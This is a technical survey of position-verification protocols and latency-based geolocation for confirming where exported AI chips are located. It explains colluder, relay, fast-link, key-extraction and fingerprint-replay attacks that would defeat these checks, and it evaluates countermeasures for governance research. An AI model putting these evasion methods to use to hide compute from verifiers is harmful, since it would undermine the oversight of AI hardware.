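Adding a third or fourth verifier does not close the gap. More verifiers add conditions, which can exclude positions that two verifiers would allow, but every point on the straight line from a verifier to the claimed position P still meets all the conditions for answering that verifier. Moving from P towards the verifier shortens the answer's path by the distance moved and lengthens the path of any other verifier's challenge by at most the same amount. The total path is never longer than the honest prover's, so the verifiers cannot exclude these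 points without also rejecting the honest prover.

Classical timing can still confirm that a device is close to a verifier. Kavuri and colleagues note that ordinary ranging can make the permitted region as small as the equipment allows, so long as that region contains a verifier. For example, a station that verifies devices in a single building can be placed inside it and accept only replies fast enough to have come from within the building. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because colluders would have to bring a device into the building. This approach requires a trusted station at every site.

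## Assumptions that restore security without quantum signals

When a trusted station at every site is too expensive, a classical protocol can still be secure if the colluders lack something the theorem assumes they have. Researchers have tried limiting the colluders' memory, hiding the verifiers, and giving the prover an identity that nobody can copy.

### Broadcasting more than the colluders can keep

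After their impossibility proof, Chandran and colleagues present a protocol that withstands any number of colluders with unlimited computing power, as long as their combined memory is limited. The verifiers broadcast a random string so long that the colluders can store only part of it. The conference paper calls this setting the bounded storage model. The full version instead uses the bounded retrieval model, a close variant that limits how much an attacker can extract from the data.

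On the 300 km line between verifiers A and B, with the prover claiming to be at 150 km, the protocol works as follows.

1. A and B agree on a short random key K over their secret channel.
2. At time 0, A broadcasts a very long random string X, and B broadcasts K. Both reach the 150 km mark at 0.5 ms.
3. The prover uses K to select a few bits of X as the string passes, and sends those bits to A.
4. A, which selected the same bits while sending X, checks that the right answer arrives by 1.0 ms.

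At 0.5 ms the key has not yet passed the 150 km mark, so colluders between A and the mark have had to choose which parts of X to store without knowing K. Colluders beyond the mark already have K but have not seen X, and nothing they learn about X from then on can reach A by 1.0 ms. Any answer that reaches A on time therefore depends only on K and the stored part of X.

Suppose the colluders store half the bits of X. They know each selected bit with probability 1/2 and otherwise guess, so they get it right with probability 3/4. If K selects 155 bits, their chance of getting them all right is below 2⁻⁶⁴. Even if they store 99% of X, selecting about 8,850 bits reduces their chance to the same level. The proof also covers colluders who store a summary of X instead of individual bits. The prover needs less than a kilobyte to specify 155 positions in a one-terabyte string.

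The limit must also cover whatever the colluders send one another. Otherwise two of them could keep X without storing it, by sending it back and forth.

In three dimensions, the protocol uses four verifiers. The first broadcasts a key K₁ and the others broadcast long strings X₁, X₂ and X₃, timed so that everything arrives together at the claimed position. The prover uses K₁ to extract K₂ from X₁, K₂ to extract K₃ from X₂, and K₃ to extract K₄ from X₃, then returns K₄ to all four verifiers. A device anywhere else is farther from at least one verifier than the claimed position is, so it receives that verifier's broadcast late.

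In this version, the verifiers would have to store all three long strings to check the answer, because the verifier that sends X₂ does not know which parts of it matter. That depends on X₁. Chandran and colleagues fix this by letting the verifiers choose all four keys beforehand. The verifier that sends X₁ also masks K₂ by taking its exclusive-or with the bits that K₁ extracts from X₁, and broadcasts the result. The next two verifiers do the same with K₃ and K₄. A prover at the right place can remove each mask in turn, and the verifiers already know K₄, so they can check the answer without storing the strings.

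Brody and colleagues point out that after a device passes this test, an attacker in the middle could take over its conversation with the verifiers. To prevent this, Chandran and colleagues also designed a protocol that gives the verifiers and the device at the claimed position a shared secret key. This is harder because colluders can still use the key if they work it out a minute too late. With four long strings, several colluders could recover the whole key, so the protocol uses five. It also excludes some positions inside the tetrahedron for which all the broadcasts would meet again at a second point outside it.

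### A limit on what colluders may compute

According to Brody and colleagues, Chandran and colleagues' proof required both the memory limit and the assumption that a device receiving several strings at once cannot compute a joint function of them. The device may compute many functions of each string separately, and may choose each one based on earlier results. A real device, however, could combine two passing strings bit by bit and keep a short summary of the result. Chandran and colleagues left removing this assumption as an open problem.

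Brody and colleagues connect the problem to communication complexity, which studies how many bits several parties must exchange to compute a function of their combined inputs. In the relevant version, each player has a string written on their forehead and sees every string but their own. Each player sends one message to a referee, who sees none of the strings and must compute the function from the messages.

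If the players can do this with short messages, colluders can defeat the corresponding positioning protocol with little memory. Suppose three verifiers stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle with 300 km sides, the claimed position is the centre, and each verifier sends its string at time 0. The strings from two corners both reach the midpoint of the side between them after 0.5 ms. A colluder there sees every string but one, as a player in the game does, and broadcasts the message that player would send.

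A colluder beside each verifier acts as the referee. By 1.0 ms it has the messages from the two nearer midpoints and the strings from the other two corners, so it can compute the third message itself. An honest prover's answer is not due until 1.155 ms. The colluders have kept only as many bits as the players would have exchanged.

A secure protocol therefore needs a function that takes a lot of communication to compute when each player sends a single message. The honest prover, however, should have to read only a few bits of each string, so players who can talk back and forth can compute the function with little communication by reading those bits out to one another. Finding a function that requires a lot of communication in the first setting but little in the second is a long-standing open problem. Some such protocols may still be secure against colluders, but proving one secure would also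 solve the open problem.

Brody and colleagues offer two ways around it. In the first, three verifiers send short random strings and the fourth sends one long string. The prover joins the short strings together, applies a set of hash functions to find which bits of the long string to read, and returns those bits. No device away from the claimed position has all three short strings early enough to know which bits to keep. The proof uses the random oracle model, which treats a hash function as a truly random function that parties can only query. The hashing seems to be essential. If the prover simply added the short strings together to choose which bit to read, known results imply that colluding provers could succeed with messages much shorter than the long string.

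In the second, each verifier sends a long string of ℓ elements from a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add and multiply. The prover multiplies the first elements of all four strings together, then the second elements, and so on, and returns the sum of the products:

y = x¹₁x²₁x³₁x⁴₁ + x¹₂x²₂x³₂x⁴₂ + … + x¹ℓx²ℓx³ℓx⁴ℓ,

where the upper number identifies the string. The prover needs hardly any memory, since it only keeps a running total, but it has to process every element of every string. The verifiers must either store the strings or generate them from short seeds, and with seeds the protocol is no longer secure against unlimited computing power.

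| Protocol in three dimensions | Long strings | What the prover reads | Assumption beyond limited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandran and colleagues | Three | A small part of each | Colluders compute on each string separately |
| Brody and colleagues, with hashing | One | A few bits | The hash functions behave like random ones |
| Brody and colleagues, with products | Four | Everything, once | None |

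### Is the memory limit realistic?

Chandran and colleagues considered it plausible that colluders could not record everything, because the data passes at high speed and the verifiers could use several sources broadcasting at different frequencies. They also suggested an explosion as a source of noise that devices can measure but not store.

However, the colluders do not have to store the whole stream. For simplicity, the conference paper assumes that devices read the stream instantly, but a real broadcast takes time, and the key has to arrive at the start of it because the honest prover cannot store the stream either. A colluder 50 km from the claimed position, on A's side, sees the stream begin a third of a millisecond before it receives the key. It needs to store only what passes in that time, and can then pick out the right bits as they arrive, exactly as the honest prover does. A colluder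 at distance e from the claimed position therefore needs memory equal to the data rate multiplied by 2e/c, however long the broadcast lasts.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) lists a rented B200, a recent Nvidia AI chip, with 178 GiB of memory and reports a measured peak read rate of about 7 terabytes per second. To fill that memory in a third of a millisecond, the verifier would have to broadcast about 570 terabytes per second, which is some 80 times as fast as the chip reads its own memory and far beyond any radio transmitter. A colluder that moves to within 1 km needs only a fiftieth as much memory to store the same stream, and colluders can also divide the stream among many chips.

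The assumption is therefore not credible for an adversary who owns a data centre. A chip in a data centre would also receive the stream over a network cable, from equipment that already writes incoming data to memory. The protocols are valuable mainly because they show that the impossibility theorem depends on its premises and that classical position verification is possible in principle.

### Verifiers that the colluders cannot find

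The memory-bound protocols assume that the colluders know where every verifier is. An alternative is to hide some of the verifiers, which requires no giant broadcast. Čapkun and two colleagues proposed this in *Securing Localization With Hidden and Mobile Base Stations* (2006), and Čapkun, Rasmussen and colleagues developed it in *Secure Location Verification with Hidden and Mobile Base Stations* (2008). The method works with radio or ultrasound, and with measurements of either travel time or signal strength.

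A station that only listens does not reveal its position. It receives the prover's signal and checks whether the arrival time fits the claimed location. A lone cheating prover can deceive a station at a known position by delaying its signal, but it can't calculate the right delay without knowing where the station is.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims to be 1 km from its true position on flat ground, and a hidden station far away, in a random direction, accepts timing errors of up to 50 nanoseconds either way. Even if the prover delays its signal by the best amount, it passes for only about 8% of directions. With three independently placed stations, its chance of passing falls to about one in 2,000. These odds don't depend on the prover's computing power or memory.

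Colluders can do much better, even without locating the stations. Suppose six devices stand evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 100 m around the claimed position, and each uses a directional antenna to send the reply outwards into its own sixth of the plane. They time their replies as in the attack from the impossibility proof. A station directly beyond one of the devices, as seen from the claimed position, receives the reply on time. A station at the edge of a sector and at least 1 km away receives it less than 50 nanoseconds late, which is within the tolerance.

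A wider circle requires more devices, because the error at the edge of each sector grows with the radius. At 10 km the colluders need 58 devices, and at 100 km they need 182. Hidden stations therefore force colluders to use more devices or, if they have few, to stay closer to the claimed position. A hidden station inside the circle would expose them, but the verifiers would again need a station close to every site to be sure of having one there.

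Repeated tests also make a hidden station's location less secret, because provers using Chandran and colleagues' search learn one bit of information from every verdict. The verifiers could withhold a verdict, but only until they act on it. If an authority sends inspectors after every failed test, for example, the provers can eventually infer each verdict from whether inspectors arrive.

Moving a station forces an attacker who has located it to locate it again. *Secure Location Verification with a Mobile Receiver* (Baker and Martinovic, 2016) compares the times at which a signal arrives at a fixed receiver and a moving one. Movement does not defeat the circle of devices, however, because that attack does not depend on where the stations are.

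All this requires a signal that third parties can overhear. A reply sent over the Internet goes to one address, so a station listening elsewhere does not receive it.

### A key that stays inside one chip

The remaining approach is to give the honest device something the colluders cannot have. An attestation key serves this purpose as long as no copy exists outside the chip. The manufacturer certifies the matching public key. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs, usually together with a record of the software it is running. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. Alpay and Alpay describe Nvidia's version as an identity fused into the hardware, with signed measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration.

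The attack in the impossibility proof requires every colluder to run a complete copy of the honest prover's program. If the program includes a signature and the key exists in only one chip, no other device can run it, so the attack fails. Relaying messages to the chip does not shorten their journey, so every distance bound applies to that chip, and it must be where the discs overlap. In the example with verifiers 200 km apart and round-trip times of 0.8 and 0.9 ms, the overlap is a lens 55 km wide.

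The key also makes it easier to allow for processing time. Since only one chip can produce the signature, the verifier need only consider how fast the owner can run that chip, not the fastest conceivable device. Suppose a signature normally takes 5 ms. If the verifier subtracts nothing from the round-trip time, the distance bound is 750 km too loose. If it subtracts the full 5 ms and the owner can speed the chip up by 10%, the chip can be at most 75 km farther away than it seems.

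To prevent terrorist fraud, the chip must not only keep the key inside but also carry out the timed exchange internally and never release the bits for it in advance.

Once somebody extracts the key, the theorem applies again, because the owner can load copies into cheap devices, place them between the verifiers and the claimed position, and run the standard attack. A simpler attack is to leave one device with a copied key at the claimed position and ship the chip abroad. Better clocks, more verifiers or a cleverer protocol would not help, because a device holding the key is actually at that position.

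Nobody can yet rely on the keys in AI chips to withstand a well-resourced owner with physical access. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect safeguards built into chips to be vulnerable to circumvention until research advances substantially. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list resistance to physical attack among the open challenges in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

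A key that an owner could extract with great effort may still be useful if every chip has its own key, because somebody who wants to hide 1,000 chips must then extract 1,000 keys without ruining the chips. The effort per chip then matters more than whether extraction is possible. This protection disappears if many chips share a key. It also disappears if the manufacturer's certifying key leaks, because an attacker could then certify any device.

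### Recognising a chip by its hardware

The fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose in place of a key come from small manufacturing differences, so there is no stored secret to extract. Before this idea was applied to AI chips, engineers had built circuits called physically unclonable functions, whose tiny delays differ from one copy to the next. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a web page could distinguish graphics processors of identical design. The page has the processor draw several points in parallel, slows down the unit drawing one of them, and times the drawing. Repeating this for other points shows how the units differ in speed.

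Tee and Happel's test records the order in which a chip's processing units reach a shared counter. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H200 has many of these units working in parallel. One thread on each unit waits for a short pseudorandom delay, then reads the counter and increases it by one. The number it reads is how many other threads reached the counter before it. The order varies from chip to chip, and the numbers from many rounds, joined together, form the fingerprint.

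If a chip had only one fixed fingerprint, its owner could record it and replay it after moving the chip. The delays and the choice of threads therefore depend on a seed, a number supplied by the verifier, and each seed gives a different fingerprint. Before a chip is sold, the manufacturer or an inspector runs the test with many seeds and stores the results. The verifier later sends one of these seeds, using each at most once, and compares the chip's answer with the stored one.

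Tee and Happel tested 24 H200s, rented through a cloud service, running each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of each ten runs for registration and the other two as later checks. In a single check, the closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they used the better match from two checks, the rate was 100% (98.5% to 100%). A random guess would be right about 4% of the time. In a separate test with eight chips and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

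These are good results for chips of the same model, but the test was small. Twenty-four chips form 276 pairs that the method might confuse, while 100,000 chips form about five billion. Picking the closest match is also easier than verifying a device, because the closest match is always a registered chip, even if the device that answered is an impostor. To reject impostors, a verifier needs a limit on how much difference it will tolerate, and Tee and Happel don't report error rates for any such limit. They also leave open whether fingerprints survive transport, power cycles and changes in temperature.

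Alpay and Alpay provide some evidence on stability. They measured how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the chip's memory, and on one chip under full load the pattern barely changed in six hours. They also told two chips apart without error, but the two were different products with different numbers of processing units. They rely on earlier research for separating chips of the same model.

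Registration would occupy each chip for nearly 12 hours before its sale, since a daily check for five years requires about 1,800 seeds and each seed needs eight runs of about 2.9 seconds. The list of seeds must then stay secret, because an owner who obtained it could record one answer for each seed in about an hour and a half, ship the chip abroad, and replay the answers for the next five years.

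### Answering a fingerprint test from a distance

In its present form, the fingerprint test gives very little information about distance. In 2.9 seconds, light can reach a point 435,000 km away, farther than the Moon, and return. The verifier has to subtract the running time, so the accuracy of the distance bound depends on how precisely it can predict that time. If the running time varies by 1%, or the owner can speed up the calculation by 1%, the chip may be 4,350 km farther away than it seems. Keeping the error below 100 km requires a prediction accurate to about 0.02%. Tee and Happel recognise both problems and note that an owner might gain time by using a faster program or overclocking.

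In Brands and Chaum's protocol, the prover signs a record of the timed exchange afterwards, so a slow signature can stay out of the exchange. The prover cannot use a fingerprint this way, because the verifier can check only answers to seeds registered before the sale, and those seeds cannot depend on what happened in the exchange.

Two devices can therefore pass a fast location test followed by a fingerprint test. One is at the claimed position and answers the fast challenges. When the seed arrives, it forwards it to the real chip abroad and returns the chip's answer. If the verifier tolerates 1% variation in a run of 2.9 seconds, the chip can be almost 3,000 km away at the end of a straight optical fibre. If the fast test requires a signature, the device at the claimed position also needs a copy of the key, but fingerprints are supposed to protect against copied keys.

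Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint prevents this kind of relay because a substitute device cannot reproduce the registered pattern. This holds if the substitute has to answer everything itself. But their certificate combines a fingerprint that takes about 2.5 seconds with separate measurements of network delay, and it does not prove that the same machine produced both. A provider could run the customer's test on a distant chip while a nearby machine responds to the network measurements. Alpay and Alpay limit their claim to cooperative hosts.

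The owner might also not need the chip. If software could predict the outcome of the race accurately and quickly enough, the owner could produce answers anywhere and copy the program as easily as a key. Tee and Happel say that only repeated attempts to break the method can show whether this is feasible, and that inside knowledge of the chip's design would greatly help an attacker. They suggest developing many fingerprint tests and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who has learned to imitate the known tests still risks facing a new one. But the verifier can only use a new test if it has reference results from the genuine chip, so somebody must also run the reserve tests before the sale and keep both the tests and the results secret from the buyer.

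## How well Internet delay measures distance

A key that never leaves the chip ties each timed reply to that chip, but the accuracy of the location estimate depends on the network between the chip and the verifiers. Over the Internet, the verifiers are servers at known locations, called landmarks. Internet packets follow indirect cable routes, wait in queues and pass through equipment that neither side controls, so most of the round-trip time may be unrelated to distance.

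### Where the milliseconds go

Suppose the packets travel through a length L₁ of fibre on the way out and L₂ on the way back, at speed v. They also spend a total time q in routers and queues, and the device needs a time p to reply. The round-trip time is then

T = (L₁ + L₂)/v + q + p.

The verifier has to estimate the straight-line distance d, but can assume only that L₁ and L₂ are both at least d. *GeoFINDR* (Ider and Laurent, 2025) plots the delays between one landmark and others at known positions. Round trips of about 20 ms corresponded to distances from 250 to 1,100 km. A round trip through straight fibre would take only 2.5 ms at 250 km and 10.8 ms at 1,100 km.

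Queues are the easiest problem to deal with. They can only add time, so a landmark can send many pings (short messages that ask for an immediate reply) and keep the fastest result. Cho, Weinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*, tested how stable this minimum is on the anchors (best-connected servers) of RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices. Over one day, the minimum times from any two hours had a correlation of at least 99.5%.

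But repeating the measurement doesn't shorten an indirect route. *Aspen* (2026) reports round-trip times between 12 North American regions of Google's cloud. For 12 of the 66 pairs, sending data through a third region was faster than sending it directly. For one pair, the round trip took 41.7 ms directly and 29.0 ms through a third region. Distant landmarks are especially unreliable. Cho and colleagues cite research showing that other effects probably outweigh distance when the one-way time exceeds 30 ms.

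A packet and its reply may also take different routes. If the packet takes 12 ms and the reply 8 ms, halving the round-trip time gives 10 ms, although the 8 ms trip reflects the distance better. Timing each direction separately normally requires a clock at both ends, and a dishonest device can misreport the time on its clock.

Local equipment can add substantial delay. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (2026) found that the Wi-Fi and local network on two cruise ships typically added 8 to 9 ms. That is enough to loosen a distance bound by 1,200 km or more. A wired server should add much less delay.

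### Two ways to turn a delay into a distance

The physical bound d ≤ cT/2, where c is the speed of light in a vacuum, holds against any single prover. Detours, queues and slow replies only loosen it.

A calibrated estimate uses the delays that the Internet typically produces. In the simplest version, landmarks ping one another, and the verifier calculates a speed for each pair from the known distance dᵢⱼ and the fastest round-trip time Tᵢⱼ. The highest of these speeds becomes the limit for the prover:

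v_cal = max(2dᵢⱼ/Tᵢⱼ), and d ≤ v_cal T/2.

Cho and colleagues used this method to obtain a speed of 153 km per millisecond for their 780 anchors, compared with a 2006 estimate of 133. A reply after 20 ms therefore gives a distance about 15% greater at the first speed than at the second.

| Speed assumed | Kilometres per millisecond | Greatest distance for 20 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Light in a vacuum | 300 | 3,000 km |
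| Light in fibre | 204 | 2,040 km |
| Calibrated on anchors, 2022 | 153 | 1,530 km |
| Estimate from 2006 | 133 | 1,330 km |

The calibrated distances are tighter because they assume that the prover's connection is no faster than the fastest one in the sample. If the prover has a faster path, it can be farther away than the estimate allows.

Using the speed of light in fibre to limit distance also assumes that the signal travels no faster than that. Marques and Gasser (2026), in *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, used a limit of 204 km per millisecond to check four commercial databases of Internet address locations against about 2.3 billion RIPE Atlas measurements from the first half of 2026. They call an entry provably incorrect if it lies outside the area that the measured delay allows, provided the measuring device's position is correct. This speed limit is reasonable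 for ordinary addresses, but not for a cheat with a link faster than fibre.

Calibration also goes out of date. By May 2025, new ground stations for the Starlink satellite network had roughly halved delays in most African countries, according to *Investigating Web Content Delivery Performance over Starlink* (2025). A calibration made before that change would place many of these users too close to the landmark.

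A speed limit that is too low can also reject true locations. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) used four ninths of the speed of light, the same 133 km per millisecond, and discarded 89 of its 522 measurements because they implied a higher speed. This was cautious in a study looking for data stored outside the EU. In export control, a similar rule could lead to false accusations against owners with fast connections.

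### The main methods

Gueye and colleagues introduced constraint-based geolocation in 2004. Each landmark pings the others, plots distance against delay, and draws a straight line above the points to give the greatest plausible distance for any delay. The verifier uses these lines to draw a disc around each landmark and looks for the target where the discs overlap. Ider and Laurent list a later version for locating cloud data, with a median error of 166 km and errors below 626 km in 90% of cases. That version assumed the provider might move data to save money but would not keep extra copies to deceive the customer.

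Client Presence Verification (*CPV*; Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) checks a claimed position instead of estimating an unknown one. It uses three verifiers that form a triangle around the claimed position. The protocol measures the connections between the verifiers and from each verifier to the client. For each connection, it estimates the delay in each direction without relying on the client's clock, and keeps the smaller value. It then treats each millisecond as a kilometre and calculates the area of the verifiers' triangle and of the three triangles that the client forms with pairs of verifiers. The three areas add up to exactly the area of the verifiers' triangle if the client is inside it, and to more if the client is outside.

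For example, if the verifiers are 6 ms apart, the large triangle has an area of 15.6. A client at the centre should be about 3.5 ms from each verifier. If each delay rises to 4 ms, the smaller triangles' areas add up to 23.8, about 50% more. So the test needs a tolerance, which the verifiers set using machines at known positions. They repeat the measurement and accept the claim if enough rounds pass.

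Congestion that slows all six connections equally cancels out because only the proportions between the delays matter. But this also means CPV does not enforce a physical speed limit. A client outside the triangle may appear to be inside if its connections are faster than those between the verifiers.

In tests in the United States and Canada, CPV rejected 97% of the false claims (1,749 of 1,803) made by clients more than 200 km from the claimed position. The smallest usable triangle had the area of a circle about 400 km in radius, nearly the size of France. *Securing Internet geolocation* (Abdou, 2018) reports a false acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 2%, with slightly worse results over Wi-Fi.

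*VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) needs no trusted landmarks. It is designed for networks such as Nym, an anonymity service whose users want their traffic to pass through several countries. Every node is both a landmark and a prover. After the nodes commit to their keys, a random number determines each node's 40 to 80 partners, so attackers cannot choose accomplices to measure them. The nodes publish their fastest round-trip times, and anyone can use these to calculate the most likely positions with a model of how Internet speed varies with distance.

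On the live Nym network, where 3,460 nodes had installed a version with VerLoc, the median error was 60 km. In simulations under harder conditions, VerLoc had a median error of 103 km and placed 92% of nodes in the correct country. Half of the nodes had errors larger than the median, so these figures are not distance bounds.

*BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, calculates how far a device could be from its claimed position. It takes the fastest of 20 replies at each landmark and replaces the straight calibration line with a curve that follows the greatest distances observed and never falls as the delay increases. The curve is needed because a delay of 30 ms corresponded to anything from about 400 to 1,500 km in the paper's data.

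Suppose a landmark is at distance a from the claimed position, and its curve allows the device to be up to D away. In a direction at angle θ from the line leading away from the landmark, the device can be at most

R(θ) = √(D² − a² sin²θ) − a cos θ

from the claimed position. If a is 300 km and D is 500 km, this gives 200 km directly away from the landmark, 400 km to either side, and 800 km back past the landmark. Landmarks on other sides reduce the longer distances. If all landmarks are honest, the verifier takes the smallest limit in each direction, and the largest of these is the final uncertainty.

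Sheng and colleagues tested 450 devices in the United States. The table gives approximate shares of devices whose uncertainty was below each limit.

| Landmarks | Below 100 km | Below 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20% | 80% |
| 37 | 25% | 85% |
| 450 | 45% | 95% |

The study also used 206 devices in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba that falsely claimed to be in the United States. All had an uncertainty above 1,000 km, so rejecting devices above that limit caught every false claim. It also rejected 5% of honest devices, even with 450 landmarks. Raising the limit to 1,500 km reduced false rejections to 2% but let through about a tenth of the false claims.

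With 450 landmarks, the share of honest devices below 1,000 km was 95% using the curve, about 85% using the straight line of constraint-based geolocation, and 67% using the speed of light in fibre. A bound based on the speed of light in a vacuum would be looser still, so much of the accuracy comes from assuming that cheats have ordinary connections.

In 2025, GeoFINDR had a smaller error, averaging 22.6 km even when the claimed position was false. It compares a machine's delays with those of landmarks at known positions and estimates the machine's position from the landmarks with the most similar pattern. But Ider and Laurent tested a single computer near Paris, in a region with many landmarks. The measurements also run inside the customer's virtual machine, on hardware that the cloud provider controls, so the provider could change the measured times by altering the machine's clock.

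### Dishonest landmarks and colluding provers

A dishonest landmark can do more damage than a dishonest prover acting alone, because the prover can only add delay, while the landmark can report any time at all. By reporting a very short time, it can draw a small disc around a false position and exclude the true one. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), which adapts these ideas to websites, assumes that verifiers report their measurements honestly.

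BFT-PoLoc ignores the smallest limits in each direction, up to the number that dishonest landmarks might have supplied. If three of ten landmarks might be dishonest, for example, the device may be anywhere that at least seven discs cover. This precaution makes the location estimate less precise because the smallest discs, which usually belong to nearby landmarks, are also the most useful. Sheng and colleagues report a classification error of 12% when 2% of landmarks are dishonest. VerLoc tolerates a larger dishonest share in its simulations, where attackers need over 20% of the nodes to make honest nodes harder to verify and over 30% to get false positions accepted.

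A landmark can also distort the calibration by claiming to be farther away than it is. This makes the Internet look faster, which raises the curve and enlarges every disc. Sheng and colleagues therefore discard the pairs with the highest ratio of distance to delay. However, an honest pair with an exceptionally fast connection looks the same as a dishonest one, and discarding it can push the curve below distances that are possible. To allow for this, they suggest adding a safety margin, and use a factor of 1.2 in one example.

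None of this protects against colluding provers, because every landmark then reports a true time, leaving nothing suspicious to discard. The percentage of dishonest participants that BFT-PoLoc tolerates refers to landmarks, not to several devices using the same prover's key. VerLoc's attackers may control many nodes, but each node has its own key.

Several machines often answer for one address without any fraud. Large Internet services use anycast, in which machines in different places share an address and the network selects which one each user reaches. Marques and Gasser remove anycast addresses from their data by looking for discs that don't overlap. Colluders who delay their replies by the right amount pass this check.

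### Added delay, proxies and fast links

Adding delay works best as an attack on methods that treat a long delay as evidence of a long distance. In *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation* (2017), Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot showed that an adversary could misrepresent its position by more than 15,000 km, and in some cases appear within 100 km of a place it chose. If a method uses delay only to set a maximum distance, the verifier can reject a slow device's claim as too uncertain, as BFT-PoLoc does. This also penalises honest devices with poor connections.

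Proxies and virtual private networks (VPNs), which pass traffic through a server elsewhere, can hide an Internet address but usually add delay. Sheng and colleagues tested eight devices in Europe and South America that claimed to be in the United States. The uncertainty for these devices was at least about 5,000 km without a VPN and exceeded 9,000 km in the worst cases with one. According to Abdou, a proxy that serves many clients also creates queues, which eventually cause CPV to reject all the clients.

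These results apply to ordinary proxies, but a well-chosen relay can be faster than the usual route. In the example from *Aspen*, the relay cut the round-trip time by 30%. If a verifier had calibrated its estimate on direct routes like the one in that example, a prover using the relay would seem 30% closer. The signals would still travel no faster than light, and the prover would not need to own any cable.

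Private links can reduce the delay further. Dark fibre, installed cable that others can lease for their own traffic, may offer a straighter path with fewer queues. Microwave links and hollow-core fibre, in which light travels mostly through air instead of glass, carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum. In 2024, Cho and colleagues considered hollow-core fibre not yet usable over long distances. If a prover has a link this fast for the whole route and its reply arrives after 20 ms, it can be almost 3,000 km away, nearly double the calibrated limit of 1,530 km.

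Satellite links are less useful over short distances. A round trip through a satellite at an altitude of 550 km takes at least 7.3 ms, even if the signal covers no distance along the ground. *Deciphering Region-Level Signatures from Latency Measurements in LEO Satellite Internet* (2026) measured minimum times of about 15 to 18 ms in Seattle and two other places. In Ulukhaktok, in the Canadian Arctic, where traffic also enters the Internet through Seattle, the minimum was 35 to 40 ms. On the cruise ships, the delay to Starlink's gateway stayed near 20 ms throughout the voyage, so it revealed little about where the ships were.

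Sheng and colleagues prove that a dishonest device cannot be farther from its claimed position than the calculated uncertainty. But the proof assumes that the calibration never underestimates the distance from an honest landmark, and a fast link can cause an underestimate. Their 206 false claimants were ordinary RIPE Atlas devices, so the experiment did not test that assumption against a dishonest device with a private link. IAPS argues that such attacks need significant resources and risk detection by other checks. That may deter a small smuggler, but an organisation that can fill a data centre with AI chips can probably afford to lease a cable.

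### South-East Asia and the Gulf

The error figures for CPV, BFT-PoLoc and GeoFINDR come from North America and France, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* names Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia as locations with a high risk of chip diversion. Calibrations from North America or France may not work there, since cable routes and connections between networks differ. IAPS warns that where infrastructure is less developed, even domestic traffic may pass through another country, which makes a nearby chip seem distant.

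Landmarks are also scarcer in Asia than in Europe. In December 2022, Cho and colleagues counted 438 RIPE Atlas anchors in Europe and 122 in Asia, which has more than four times the area. The network has since grown, and *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026) gives a worldwide total of 1,771 registered anchors.

Commercial location databases cannot fill the gap. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) checked four of them against known positions in 175 countries. The databases were wrong by more than 100 km for 53% to 61% of observations in Asia and 9% to 20% in Europe. They named the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases overall, but they look up an IP address instead of timing a reply, and a proxy can change that address. IPinfo, one of the database companies, told Nabi and colleagues that measuring stations are harder to set up in the Global South.

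A verifier may not need calibration if a landmark is close enough to the chip. If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 12 ms, the chip must be within 1,800 km, even if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. This excludes the Chinese island of Hainan, which is more than 1,900 km away, and a chip in Singapore with a normal connection should meet the limit easily. The limit is much tighter in the Gulf, because the Iranian coast is only about 150 km from Dubai. To exclude Iran, a landmark in Dubai would need a reply in under 1 ms, including the device's response time. The landmark would have to be in or near the same city as the chip, and a signature that takes a few milliseconds would make the test useless unless the verifier could safely subtract that time.

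## Latency-based schemes for locating AI chips

The best-known proposal for locating exported AI chips, which Brass and Aarne set out for IAPS in 2024, needs less precision than general geolocation because it only checks that a chip is not in a restricted country, such as China or Russia. Brass and Aarne distinguish this from finding a chip that could be anywhere, which takes many landmarks and a good model of how the Internet carries traffic. One landmark in a permitted country is enough to show that a chip isn't in China, if the chip replies too quickly for the reply to have come from there.

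### From landmark to inspection

A later outline by IAPS turns the idea into a procedure, which runs roughly as follows.

1. During production, the manufacturer stores an attestation key in each chip and issues a certificate for it. A registry can record who bought the chip and where it should be.
2. The operator of the scheme sets up landmarks, possibly on servers rented from cloud companies, with more of them near restricted countries.
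3. The chip's owner adjusts the firewall to let the landmarks' messages through and connects the chip to one landmark. That landmark gives the chip's address to others within range of the claimed location.
4. Each landmark sets up an encrypted connection, verifies the chip's identity and times a series of pings, typically 20. It keeps the fastest time.
5. The landmarks convert these times into distances and check whether the chip could be in a restricted country.
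6. If they can't rule that out, they repeat the measurement over hours or days. If the result persists, analysts compare it with the route the packets took and with information from Internet providers before anyone opens a formal investigation.

The fourth step locates the chip only if the chip itself has to do something between the ping and the reply. A graphics processor (GPU) generally can't run the protocol alone, so the ordinary processor (CPU) in its server does. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the GPU is in Shenzhen. If the GPU signs only once, at the start of the connection, the server can forward that untimed request to Shenzhen and then answer all 20 pings itself, so the pings would locate the server. To locate the GPU, the landmark has to send a fresh random number with each ping and stop its clock only when it has the GPU's signature on that number. IAPS specifies that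 the CPU should pass on signed messages but never generate them. It adds that newer products with both processors in one unit limit how far apart the two can be.

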